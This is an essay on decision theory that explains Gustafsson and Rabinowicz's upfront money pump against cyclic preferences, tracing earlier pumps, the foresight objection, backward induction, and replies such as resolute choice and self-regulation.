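# Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump

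## Earlier money pumps and the objection from foresight, 1955 to 2014

A money pump is a series of offers through which an agent, acting on its own preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that some patterns of preference are irrational, usually cyclic ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. An agent could escape, or arguably escape, the older pumps by thinking ahead. In the upfront money pump, a recent design, the agent knows every offer in advance and still pays at the first one. The philosophers Gustafsson and Rabinowicz introduced it in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), and Gustafsson made it central to a defence of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

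### Cyclic preferences

To strictly prefer A to B, written A ≻ B, is to like A more than B and to choose A when only those two are on offer. Suppose cups of coffee A, B and C contain one, two and three lumps of sugar. Someone who can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, may prefer the cup with less sugar in each pair to limit their intake. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer C to A because they care more about the sweeter taste than about limiting sugar. Their preferences are then A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

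Each of these comparisons has a sensible reason behind it, so cycles are harder to dismiss than they look. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) gives a starker case, in which someone compares a hundred options on a hundred criteria and prefers whichever option wins on more of them. With the right rankings, the second option beats the first on ninety-nine criteria, the third beats the second on ninety-nine, and so on up to the hundredth, but the first beats the hundredth on ninety-nine.

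The pumps also need an assumption about fees. A souring of A, written A−, is an option just like A except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, for instance A minus a small sum of money. Gustafsson assumes that if a rational agent prefers A to B, it also prefers some souring of A to B. The idea is that an agent with a strict preference would give up at least a little to satisfy it. Otherwise an agent with cyclic preferences could avoid the pump by never preferring to pay for anything. The assumption seems doubtful for an agent that cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as whole cents. For such agents Gustafsson replaces the certain fee with a chance of paying one.

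### The standard pump

The agent starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange, and since C ≻ A, the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C, and since B ≻ C, the agent accepts again. Finally, the trader offers A−, which is A minus a small fee, for B, and since A− ≻ B, the agent accepts. The agent ends up with A−, though it could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

Gustafsson tells this as a story set in 1955. A dean has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate holds A but prefers C, which pays a lot more, and pays the dean $20 to switch. The candidate then pays another $20 to swap C for B, which is more prestigious for only slightly less money, and a third $20 to swap B for A for the same reason. The candidate now has the original contract again and is $60 poorer, and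 the dean is already offering C again.

The story adapts one from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955) by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the idea. In their version, a "cynical department head" charges a Mr. S. $25 a time. The bribes illustrate a complaint they had already made, that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three posts because whichever he takes, he prefers another.

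An agent exploited by the standard pump in this way is a myopic chooser, which treats each offer as if it were its only choice. Planning ahead does not necessarily help. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best without asking whether it will later abandon that plan. Cyclic preferences make it unclear which plan looks best, since every outcome loses to another. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes an option only if some rival beats both that option and everything the option beats. The rule excludes A−, because A beats both A− and B, the only outcome A− beats, but it permits B. A naive chooser may therefore plan to make two trades and stop at B. When the third offer arrives, A is no longer available, so the agent chooses A− over B and pays.

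### Schick's objection

In 1986, Frederic Schick raised what became the standard objection. A person making a cycle of trades can notice what is happening and refuse to continue. "He need not act as if he wore blinders," Schick wrote, in a passage that Rabinowicz quotes.

Rabinowicz insists that a money pump counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knows at least as much as the would-be exploiter, including the whole plan of offers, and still does badly by its own standards. A defender of the pump might get the agent to make the trades by hiding future offers from it. But the agent's loss would then be no evidence that its preferences are irrational, because a trader who knows more than his customer can take money from a perfectly rational person.

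An agent with that knowledge can use backward induction. It predicts what it would do at later choice nodes (the points at which it accepts or refuses an offer), starting from the last, and uses those predictions to choose now. An agent that reasons this way is a sophisticated chooser. At the third node of the standard pump, it would take A− over B. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave it with A−, while refusing would leave it with C. Since it prefers C to A, it presumably also prefers C to A−, so it would refuse. Accepting the first trade would then leave it with C, and refusing would leave it with A. It prefers C, so it trades once and keeps C, having paid nothing.

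The result holds without that presumption. If the agent instead preferred A− to C, it would foresee that making the first trade would leave it with A−, and it would keep A. Either way, the agent knows what it will end up with if it makes the first trade, so it trades only if it prefers that to what it already has. Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that foresight stops the pump. Rabinowicz agreed in 1995, and by 2000 he was calling this the "modern view".

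### The pump with repeated offers

Rabinowicz then found a way around the foresight objection. In the standard pump, a refusal ends the trading, which lets the agent stop at C. In his version, a persistent trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. The trader always offers C to an agent holding A, B to an agent holding C, and A− to an agent holding B. The table works backward from the third offer and gives the agent's final holding after each choice.

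| Offer | Agent holds | Trader offers | Final holding if the agent accepts | Final holding if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | A | C | C | A |
| Third | C | B | B | C |
| Third | B | A− | A− | B |
| Second, after accepting the first | C | B | A− | B |
| Second, after refusing the first | A | C | B | C |
| First | A | C | A− | B |

In every row the agent prefers what it gets by accepting. So it makes all three trades, knowing where they lead, and ends up with A−. The agent can foresee that if it refused the first offer, it would accept the next two and finish with B rather than A.

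Rabinowicz proved that this works for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the fees are too small to reverse any preference. The agent expects to accept every later offer, so accepting the present one leaves it one step further along the cycle than refusing would, and it always prefers the option one step further along.

He did not conclude that cyclic preferences are irrational. He pointed out that a married couple with shared assets can fall into a similar trap if the wife prefers y to x and x to z while the husband prefers z to y. She trades x for y, he trades y for z, and she pays to trade z for x. They have lost money, although neither has cyclic preferences or has done anything irrational. Perhaps a single person's successive choices are like that. But the comparison is weak, because husband and wife want different things, whereas an agent in the pump has the same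 preferences at every node. Gustafsson makes this point against a related defence by Brian Hedden, and it seems right, since an agent whose preferences stay the same ought to be able to avoid a loss it foresees.

The more damaging problem was with backward induction itself. Since the 1980s, game theorists including Ken Binmore had objected that the method requires an agent to keep trusting its own rationality at nodes it could reach only by choosing irrationally. The pump with repeated offers is open to this objection. An agent might expect that if it refused the first trade, it would choose sensibly afterwards and finish with B, but that if it accepted, it would blunder by refusing both remaining trades and finish with C. Since it prefers B to C, it should refuse the first trade, and then it pays nothing.

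The prediction of blunders is consistent, though it sounds like cheating. The blunders would come only after the agent had accepted the first trade, which would already be a mistake given these predictions. Ruling out the prediction requires assuming that a rational agent would remain rational, and still trust its own rationality, just after acting irrationally. Gustafsson finds this implausible as a requirement of rationality. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that irrational acts might corrupt the agent and become a habit.

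In 2000 Rabinowicz hoped that a short pump could survive the worry, because an agent firmly convinced of its own rationality could dismiss a lapse or two as isolated mistakes. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) answered that this applies only to agents with that conviction, and that one of the final nodes can be reached only after two refusals in a row, which is already a suspicious number of isolated mistakes.

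### Two pumps without backward induction

Dougherty's own solution was to drop backward induction. His agent, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and has a pint of each. She can swap vanilla and a fee for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla. She prefers to accept each offer whatever she does about the other two, so she ends up with the same three pints and less money. Dougherty concedes that this works only for goods that come in units, and only if Jones's preferences between flavours stay the same however much ice cream she has. It fails against someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but not once they own two. The reasoning also assumes that accepting one trade has no causal influence on whether she accepts the others. Dougherty thought it enough that her choices don't change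 her later preferences and that she always chooses on the basis of her preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree because a choice made now can damage her later rationality, and an irrational Jones might turn down a trade precisely because she prefers it.

Cantwell (2002), in *The Pragmatic Stance, Whither Dutch Books and Money Pumps?*, and again in 2003, instead has the agent first pick one of three branches, which offer a choice between A− and B, between B− and C, or between C− and A. On every branch the agent prefers the soured option, so it always pays for something that it could have had for free on another branch. But it need not have started with that thing. An agent that begins with A may finish with C−, which it prefers to A, and the trader may have had to give up C to collect a small fee. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz see no clear sense in which anyone has exploited this agent.

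Gustafsson once thought the sequence of trades was unnecessary. In 2013 he argued that a single choice among A, B and C exposes the flaw just as well, because the agent will prefer another option to whichever one it picks. Levy (2014) replied in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that preferences between pairs need not settle what someone prefers when all three options are available. Piper (2014) replied in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that a single choice reveals one favourite, so a cycle can appear only over several choices.

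### When every prescribed choice is final

One can also keep backward induction and change the decision problem. A problem is BI-terminating if every choice that backward induction prescribes ends the series. The pump with repeated offers is not BI-terminating, because accepting the first trade leads to a second offer. To show that refusing the first trade is irrational, one has to know where accepting it would lead, which depends on later choices that the agent might get wrong. If the prescribed choice ends the series, its outcome does not depend on later choices. In BI-terminating problems, it is enough to assume that the agent stays rational, and trusts its own rationality, at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice.

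Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, described a problem of this sort. The agent again starts with A. Let A+ be A plus an amount of money small enough that the agent still prefers C to A+. The trader offers B for A, then C for B, then A+ for C, and this time any refusal ends the trading. The agent would refuse the last offer, since C ≻ A+. The second offer is therefore a choice between C and B, and the agent would refuse that too. The first is then a choice between B and A, so the agent refuses and keeps A. Accepting all three offers would have given it A plus the money.

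The agent has defeated its own purposes, and the argument no longer relies on the agent trusting itself after a blunder. But the agent still has what it started with, and the trader has gained nothing. Rabinowicz believed that exploiting a cyclic agent, as opposed to making it miss a benefit, would require a problem that was not BI-terminating. He made much the same remarks in 2014, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz note in the paper that proved him wrong with the upfront pump.

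## The upfront money pump of 2020 and the axiom it targets

In the standard money pump, the agent pays in the last trade, which completes the cycle. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's upfront version, the trader asks for money in his first offer, and the agent accepts because it foresees what would happen if it refused.

### The three offers

The agent starts with A and has the preferences A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, where A− is A minus a small fee. At node 1, a trader offers A− in exchange for A. If the agent refuses, he offers B for A at node 2, and if it refuses again, he offers C for A at node 3. The series ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer. An agent that refuses all three offers keeps A and pays nothing.

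These are the offers of the standard pump in reverse order. The table works backward from the last one, as a sophisticated chooser would.

| Node | Trader offers | Final holding if the agent accepts | Final holding if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | C | A |
| 2 | B | B | C |
| 1 | A− | A− | B |

At node 3 the agent would take C, since it prefers C to A. Refusing B at node 2 would therefore leave it with C, so it would take B, which it prefers to C. Refusing to pay at node 1 would therefore leave it with B, so it pays and gets A−, which it prefers to B.

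The dean from the 1955 story could run the same scheme. The candidate holds the full professorship, and the dean asks for $20 to make no further offers. If the candidate doesn't pay, the dean will offer the associate professorship and then, if the candidate declines, the assistant professorship. The candidate knows that they would accept the assistant professorship if offered it, and that they would accept the associate professorship first to avoid that outcome. They would rather pay $20 and remain a full professor than become an associate professor, so they pay.

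The design reverses the problem Rabinowicz described in 2001, in which a cyclic agent missed a free gain at the end of the series. Here the agent accepts a needless cost at the start. Gustafsson also points to a similar construction in voting theory, which Moulin described in 1983.

### Why refusing is irrational

In the upfront pump, backward induction prescribes accepting at every choice node, and accepting ends the series. The problem is therefore BI-terminating and avoids the objection about trusting oneself after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz could therefore defend the result with a proof by contradiction that needs a weaker assumption. It assumes that the agent remains rational at every node it can reach without choosing irrationally, and that it trusts itself to be rational at all such nodes. The assumption leaves open what the agent would do, or expect of itself,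 after an irrational choice.

In the version that Gustafsson gives, the proof has two steps.

1. Suppose the agent can reach all three nodes without choosing irrationally. Then it would be rational at node 3 and take C, and at node 2 it would expect this. Refusing B at node 2 would mean ending up with C, although the agent prefers B, so refusing B would be irrational. But the agent can reach node 3 only by refusing B, which contradicts the supposition. So it must be irrational to refuse at node 1 or at node 2.
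2. Now suppose the agent can reach node 2 without choosing irrationally, which means that refusing to pay at node 1 is not irrational. By the first step, refusing B at node 2 must then be the irrational choice. The agent is still rational at node 2, so it would take B there, and at node 1 it would expect this. Refusing to pay would mean ending up with B, although the agent prefers A−, so refusing to pay would be irrational. This contradicts the supposition.

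So it is irrational to refuse the first offer.

The agent can't escape this pump by predicting its own blunders, as it could in the pump with repeated offers. Suppose it predicts that if it refused to pay, it would then refuse B and C as well, and so keep A. Since it prefers A to A−, refusing to pay would be rational. But then it would reach node 2 without having made a mistake, and the assumption excludes blunders there, so it can't consistently make that prediction. In the older pump, the predicted blunders came only after a choice that the prediction itself made irrational, so nothing excluded them.

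The proof shows that refusing is irrational, but it leaves open whether paying is irrational too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that we can consistently suppose that paying is rational. It clearly is if the agent expects that it would otherwise take B, as it well might. In his book, Gustafsson also relies on the general principle that if doing something is irrational, rationality requires not doing it. Even if both choices were irrational, that would not defend the agent's preferences, since they would leave it with no rational choice.

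### Who pays

The upfront pump works against a different set of agents than the standard one does. The table shows what each of the three kinds of chooser ends up with under Gustafsson's definitions.

| Chooser | Standard pump | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A− | C |
| Naive | A, C or A−, depending on its plan | B or C, depending on its plan |
| Sophisticated | C | A− |

A myopic chooser sees the first upfront offer as a choice between A and A−, so it refuses to pay. It then refuses B, since it prefers A to B, and accepts C. The trader has exchanged C for A and collected no money.

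A naive chooser also refuses to pay at node 1, at least if it prefers C to A− and follows the rule from the previous section, which excludes A−. It may then take B at node 2. If it instead plans to keep A, it abandons that plan at node 3 and takes C.

Schick had argued that a person who saw what was coming could stop the pump, and this is true of the standard pump. In the upfront pump, however, only a sophisticated chooser pays, and it pays because it looks ahead. An agent with cyclic preferences can't protect itself by refusing to look ahead, because it would then lose money in the standard pump.

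### Longer cycles and larger sums

The pump works for a cycle of any length. Suppose the agent has the preferences X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ ≻ X₁ and starts with X₁. The trader first offers to let it keep X₁, with no more trades, for a small fee. If the agent refuses, he offers to swap X₁ for X₂, then for X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, and the series ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer. At the last node, the agent would take Xₙ because it prefers Xₙ to X₁. At the node before, it would take Xₙ₋₁ to avoid ending up with Xₙ. The same reasoning applies at each earlier node, so the agent foresees that refusing to pay would leave it with X₂. It prefers X₁ minus the fee to X₂, so it pays. With Rabinowicz's hundred options and hundred criteria, the series would contain a hundred offers, and the agent would accept the first.

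The fee need not stay small either. Suppose that for any two neighbouring options in the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, the agent would still pay one cent more for the one it prefers, however much both already cost. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then describe a "Ruinous Upfront Money Pump". It is easiest to read from the end. The last offer is C for $0.01, the one before it is B for $0.02, and the one before that is A for $0.03. Each step back costs one cent more and moves one place round the cycle. The series begins like this:

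| Offer | Option | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | $1,000,000.02 |
| Second | B | $1,000,000.01 |
| Third | C | $1,000,000.00 |
| Fourth | A | $999,999.99 |

There are just over a hundred million offers. At each one, the agent would rather accept than get the next option for one cent less. So it accepts the first and pays $1,000,000.02 for A, which it already had. This problem is also BI-terminating, so the weaker assumption about rationality is still enough.

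The assumption about prices is demanding. A candidate who cares a lot about an extra $500 of salary may well rank the three jobs differently after losing most of a million dollars. Large losses make the example more vivid, but the case against cyclic preferences doesn't depend on them. Burros complained in 1974 that money pumps need cause only negligible losses. Schick replied that any payment, however small, for something the agent could have kept for free is enough to show a fault in the preferences, and Gustafsson agrees.

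### From exploitation to irrationality

The requirement that an agent with cyclic preferences violates is Acyclicity: if X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, then the agent does not prefer Xₙ to X₁. It is not one of the four axioms from which Gustafsson derives expected utility theory, which are:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
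- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the alternative outcome is the same in both lotteries.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z.

Acyclicity follows from Transitivity. If an agent prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and so on to Xₙ, then by Transitivity it likes X₁ at least as much as Xₙ, so it can't prefer Xₙ to X₁. However, Acyclicity does not imply Transitivity.

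The 2020 paper proves only that a sophisticated agent with cyclic preferences pays. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz explicitly left open whether this shows that the agent is irrational, because a proper discussion would have needed another paper. Gustafsson took up the question in 2022 and added two principles.

The payment is irrational under the Principle of Unexploitability. Suppose an agent knows which offers it will face, could keep X by walking away from all of them, and prefers X to X−. Then it is irrational for the agent to follow a plan that gives it X−. The condition about walking away excludes cases like Cantwell's, in which the agent pays for something it did not start with. Gustafsson avoids a broader principle on which any agent is irrational if it ends up with X− when it could have had X, because in some infinite series of trades that principle would rule out clearly rational preferences.

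One objection is that the agent at node 1 can't keep A, because it can't make its future self refuse C. On this view, the only outcomes it can secure are A− and B, and it sensibly chooses the better one. Gustafsson accepts that the payment is rational given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences, since they are the reason the agent can't rely on itself to keep A. This diagnosis seems right, because an agent that preferred A to C wouldn't have this problem.

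The second addition is the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. If a set of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson motivates this by denying that there is rational luck. In his view, whether an agent is rational should not depend on which traders it happens to meet. If the principle holds, it is no objection to point out, as Pettigrew does, that an agent may think it unlikely that it will ever face a money pump, or to say, as Parfit does, that cyclic preferences can also have good effects. But the argument then implies nothing about how agents with cyclic preferences will fare in practice. Someone who thinks that preferences are irrational only if they tend to serve the agent badly has little reason to accept the principle.

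The whole argument for Acyclicity then has six premises:

- Backward induction is a requirement of rationality at nodes the agent can reach without choosing irrationally.
- The Principle of Unexploitability is a requirement of rationality.
- If a rational agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some souring of X to Y.
- What is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. This is Decision-Tree Separability, which defenders of resolute choice reject.
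- The upfront pump is possible for the options in the cycle.
- The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability is true.

The argument has to assume that the pump is possible, because some cycles involve options that no trader could offer in the right order. Gustafsson takes an example from John Broome. Someone would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But they would rather go mountaineering than stay at home when mountaineering is the only alternative, because staying at home would then be cowardly. So far there is no cycle, since staying at home is a different option depending on what they turned down. Now suppose they also prefer mountaineering to staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. That completes a cycle, but nobody can choose between those two options.

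Gustafsson answers that the person may rationally care about being a coward, but not about what the alternative was as such. The relevant option is therefore staying at home without being a coward, and a choice between that and mountaineering is possible. This keeps the pump working, but it requires a further claim about what people may rationally care about.

The upfront pump does not assume completeness. The agent compares only options that it ranks by hypothesis, preferring C to A, B to C, and A− to B. It need not have a preference between C and A−, and it could leave many other pairs of options unranked and still pay.

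### From Acyclicity to Transitivity

Suppose the coffee drinker from the previous section now cares only about taste. They are indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two lumps and three, but they still prefer three lumps to one. These preferences violate Transitivity, although they no longer contain a cycle of strict preferences.

Given Acyclicity and Completeness, only two kinds of violation remain: A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A and A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A, where ∼ means indifference. The upfront pump doesn't work directly on either, because an agent that is indifferent between C and A need not take C at node 3. Gustafsson has two ways to turn these preferences into cycles on which the pump works.

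One way to get a cycle of strict preferences is to break the indifference with a small fee. Take A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A, and let A− be A minus the fee. The agent prefers A to B by some margin, so it also prefers A− to B. It is indifferent between C and A, and A− is slightly worse than A, so it should prefer C to A−. That gives the cycle B ≻ C ≻ A− ≻ B. For A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A, the same reasoning gives A− ≻ B and C ≻ A−. The agent then also prefers C−, a slightly worse version of C, to A−. Since it is indifferent between B and C, it should prefer B to C−, which gives the cycle B ≻ C− ≻ A− ≻ B.

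The weak point is the claim that a small fee always breaks indifference, because that claim is a special case of Transitivity. A person might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the trip to Boston cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference works just like a preferential gap, which is a lack of any ranking between the two trips. He argues that a variant of his money pump for Completeness would exploit it.

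The other way uses gambles. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be three events, each with a positive probability, exactly one of which will happen. The gambles pay out as follows:

| Gamble | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

In both remaining kinds of violation, the agent prefers A to B, likes B at least as much as C, and likes C at least as much as A. So if E₁ happens, G₁ gives the agent something it prefers to what G₂ gives, and if E₂ or E₃ happens, G₁ gives something it likes at least as much. By a dominance principle, the agent should prefer G₁ to G₂. For the same reason, it should prefer G₂ to G₃, and G₃ to G₁. The trader can then run the upfront pump with the gambles in place of A, B and C.

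Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, called a 2010 version of this argument the most interesting attempt to date to extend the money pump beyond cycles. The events need positive probability because, if the agent were certain that E₁ would not happen, G₁ might have no advantage over G₂. The argument also requires the dominance principle, which the argument for Acyclicity does not need. Gustafsson argues that the usual counterexamples to Transitivity are not counterexamples to dominance, so relying on the principle does not simply assume what he wants to prove. That makes the gambles more persuasive than the fees, at least to someone who accepts dominance but doubts Transitivity.

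Without assuming Completeness, both methods can show that no chain of "at least as much" comparisons ends in a strict preference for the last option over the first. Establishing full Transitivity requires Completeness, because otherwise the agent might have no ranking between the first and last options.

The upfront pump can't establish Completeness, so Gustafsson designed the Precaution Money Pump. In this pump, an agent with a preferential gap between A and B pays at the first node to avoid the risk of ending up with something worse. For Independence, he uses the Independence Money Pump, which targets an agent that prefers A to B but prefers a chance of B to the same chance of A. This agent pays before a chance event because it foresees that it would swap B for A afterwards.

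### Words of one syllable

Gustafsson (2024) published the argument again in the journal *Erkenntnis*, using only words of one syllable. In this paper, *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, he calls cyclic preferences "a loop of likes" and the money pump a "wealth pump".

The paper also had a serious purpose, because philosophers were still dismissing money pumps as defeated by foresight. Gustafsson cites Sergio Tenenbaum (2020) and Johann Frick (2022) as examples. In a footnote, also in words of one syllable, he writes, "This point has not quite caught on yet."

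## Agents who stick to plans, and other ways of escape

An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid paying in the upfront pump by planning to refuse all three offers and then refusing them. It still has A at the end. An agent is a resolute chooser if it carries out its plans even where it would otherwise have chosen differently. Edward McClennen, who made resolute choice prominent in 1990, thought it was a better policy than backward induction. Everyone agrees that the plan would work, but they disagree about whether a rational agent with cyclic preferences could carry it out.

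The difficulty comes at node 3, where the trader offers C for A. The agent prefers C, and no further offers will follow.

The agent also needs a way to settle on this plan, since each possible outcome loses to another. Rabinowicz observes that if no outcome is worth choosing, a resolute agent has no plan to follow. The Uncovered-Choice Rule, which earlier excluded A− but permitted A, B and C, solves this problem. In 1972 Thomas Schwartz proposed a more permissive rule, which accepts every option in a cycle as long as nothing outside the cycle beats any of them. A− belongs to the cycle A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, so under Schwartz's rule an agent could resolutely plan to pay.

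### Six ways to be resolute

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of resoluteness. The table applies each to an agent that has planned to refuse every offer and has reached node 3.

| Account | Effect of adopting a plan | At node 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | The agent follows the plan whatever it prefers | It prefers C but keeps A |
| Revision | The agent changes its preferences to fit the plan | It now prefers A and keeps it |
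| Constraint | The agent can no longer depart from the plan | It prefers C but can't take it |
| Second-order | The agent gains a separate preference for steadfastness | It prefers C, but steadfastness makes it keep A |
| Fine-grained | Keeping to the plan becomes part of the outcome | It prefers A with the plan kept to C with the plan broken |
| Conservative | The agent follows the plan unless it prefers not to | It takes C |

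The conservative account doesn't help the agent escape this pump, because the agent prefers to depart from the plan. The account matters more in arguments for Completeness, where the agent often has no preference between keeping to the plan and departing from it.

Gustafsson objects to the counter-preferential account on the ground that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice. The descriptions of A and C already include everything the agent cares about, so nothing is left that could count in favour of A. David Gauthier suggested that the agent has a reason to follow the plan anyway, because without the plan it would have paid and ended up with A−, which is worse than A. Gustafsson replies, as Michael Bratman did, that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that at node 3 the choice is between A and C. This reply is convincing if the agent should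 ignore everything it can no longer get, but supporters of the counter-preferential account reject that principle, which is called Decision-Tree Separability.

McClennen held that adopting a plan changes how the agent evaluates its later options. Gustafsson thinks McClennen thereby concedes the argument, because if an agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to avoid paying, something was wrong with those preferences. He gives the same reply to the finding by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) that people don't let anyone pump them indefinitely. People who change their preferences to escape have learned that something was wrong with the old ones.

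Anyone who accepts the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability cannot defend the agent by replying that it needs different preferences only while the trader is around.

Gustafsson also argues that changing one's preferences at node 1 is an extra option that the original problem didn't include. Even if we add it, we can suppose that it would cost so much that the agent would rather pay the trader, in which case the original pump still works. He makes the same two points about the constraint account, where the agent resembles Odysseus, who could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied. He adds that making a plan does not normally take away one's ability to break it.

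Rabinowicz had considered a similar complaint in 2000, that choosing a plan and then following it adds a new move to the problem. He rejected it because a resolute agent "is not a robot" and makes a new decision at every step. His reply seems right for an agent that can still deviate from its plan, but it doesn't apply to one that has lost that ability.

### Caring about the plan

The second-order account reduces to the fine-grained one because the axioms of expected utility theory apply to an agent's overall preferences. If the agent cares about steadfastness, its preferences between outcomes should already reflect that. At node 3 it may then prefer keeping A and sticking to its plan to taking C, even though it would take C if it had made no plan.

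If we could describe outcomes as finely as we liked, no series of choices would count as irrational, because we could always find a description that made it consistent. Gustafsson's limit is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that an agent may not rationally care about the mere fact that it made a plan, and that any reasons it had for adopting the plan are no longer relevant at node 3. He admits that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which puts no limits on what an agent may care about. Someone who takes pride in finishing what they start could reasonably ask why that pride is irrational.

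Mark Machina argued in 1989 that possibilities an agent has left behind can matter. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than pick one herself. If the coin favours Abigail, she then prefers to give it to Abigail. Gustafsson answers that she cares about fairness, and that giving the treat to Benjamin after the flip would be unfair. The two outcomes therefore differ in something she may rationally care about.

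The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to the formal assumptions of Gustafsson's argument but doesn't defend cyclic preferences. The upfront pump works on an agent that remembers every offer. Gustafsson claims that the agent's memories give it no reason to turn down C.

An agent might instead care about avoiding money pumps as such. Gustafsson replies that missed opportunities are sunk costs. At the last node of the standard pump, the agent holds B and can pay to get A, which would leave it with A− (A minus the payment). It could have kept A for free earlier but no longer can, so the missed opportunity shouldn't affect whether it prefers A− to B.

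This reply is harder to apply to the upfront pump, because at node 1 the agent hasn't missed anything yet. Gustafsson therefore starts from the later nodes. Once the agent has refused to pay, it can no longer be money-pumped, so its dislike of money pumps gives it no reason to refuse C at node 3 or B at node 2. At node 1 it can foresee that it won't keep A whatever it does, so it should treat A as lost. If it still refuses to pay, it ends up with B. In the dean's office, the candidate would become an associate professor to avoid a $20 bribe, although they would rather be a full professor with $20 less.

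I find this less convincing than the reply about the standard pump.

 

Under the Principle of Unexploitability, the payment is irrational because the agent could have kept A by refusing every offer. If A is available in that sense, it is odd to tell the agent to think of A as lost. Gustafsson can answer that A is out of reach only because of the agent's own preferences. But an agent that objects to paying for what it could have kept is objecting to exactly what his principle forbids.

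### Self-regulation

Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, defended a way out that doesn't require the agent to keep to a plan. The rule is called self-regulation. In Gustafsson's description, the agent first works out which outcomes it would accept in a direct choice among all its available plans. It then avoids, if it can, any option that could lead through rational choices to an outcome it wouldn't accept in that choice.

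An agent that follows the Uncovered-Choice Rule would accept A, B or C in a direct choice, but not A−. In the upfront pump, paying leads to A−, so the agent refuses to pay. It loses no money, but it won't keep A, because it would still take C at node 3. The rule also seems compatible with Decision-Tree Separability. A is still available at node 1, so the agent isn't considering a lost option when it compares A− with A.

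Gustafsson's main objection is that his proof still applies. Refusing to pay leads to B, and the agent prefers A− to B, so refusing is irrational. Ahmed had replied that self-regulating agents avoid exploitation even if they are irrational. Gustafsson considers this beside the point, since he is asking whether the preferences are rational. Ahmed also suggested that an agent should take its later choices as given and pick an option whose outcome it would accept in a direct choice among all available plans. Gustafsson objects that this is basically self-regulation again, and so assumes what Ahmed needs to show. But the proof also assumes, and Ahmed denies, that an agent that expects to get B if it refuses should simply compare A− with B.

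Gustafsson's second answer is a pump that works on self-regulating agents. In the dean's example, suppose the candidate holds a ticket in a draw that gives them an equal chance of each of the three posts. Before the draw, the dean offers them a deal: if they pay $20, they will keep whichever post they draw and he will make no further offers. If they refuse, then after the draw he will offer them, for $40, the post they prefer to the one they drew. In the table, each minus sign stands for $20.

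| | Draws A | Draws B | Draws C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses both offers | A | B | C |
| Pays before the draw | A− | B− | C− |
| Refuses, then swaps | C−− | A−− | B−− |

Assume that $40 is too little to reverse any of the candidate's preferences. Then they will swap whichever post they draw. Refusing the first offer therefore gives them an equal chance of each post minus $40, and accepting it gives them the same chances minus $20. They would choose neither option in a direct choice, because refusing both offers gives them the same chances for free. But self-regulation forbids such options only if the agent can avoid them, and here the candidate can't. So the candidate pays $20 to keep a ticket they already had. This pump is also BI-terminating.

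The swaps leave the candidate with the same chances of the same posts and $40 less. A defender of cyclic preferences could reply that the candidate should still welcome the swaps, since whichever post they draw, they prefer what the swap gives them. Gustafsson points out that an agent with these preferences can't respect both ways of comparing gambles, which is a further argument against the preferences.

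### Whether paying shows irrationality

Other critics accept that the agent pays but deny that this reveals a fault. Jordan Howard Sobel, Teddy Seidenfeld and Lara Buchak have all argued that an agent can't secure such a plan. Gustafsson blames this inability on the agent's preferences.

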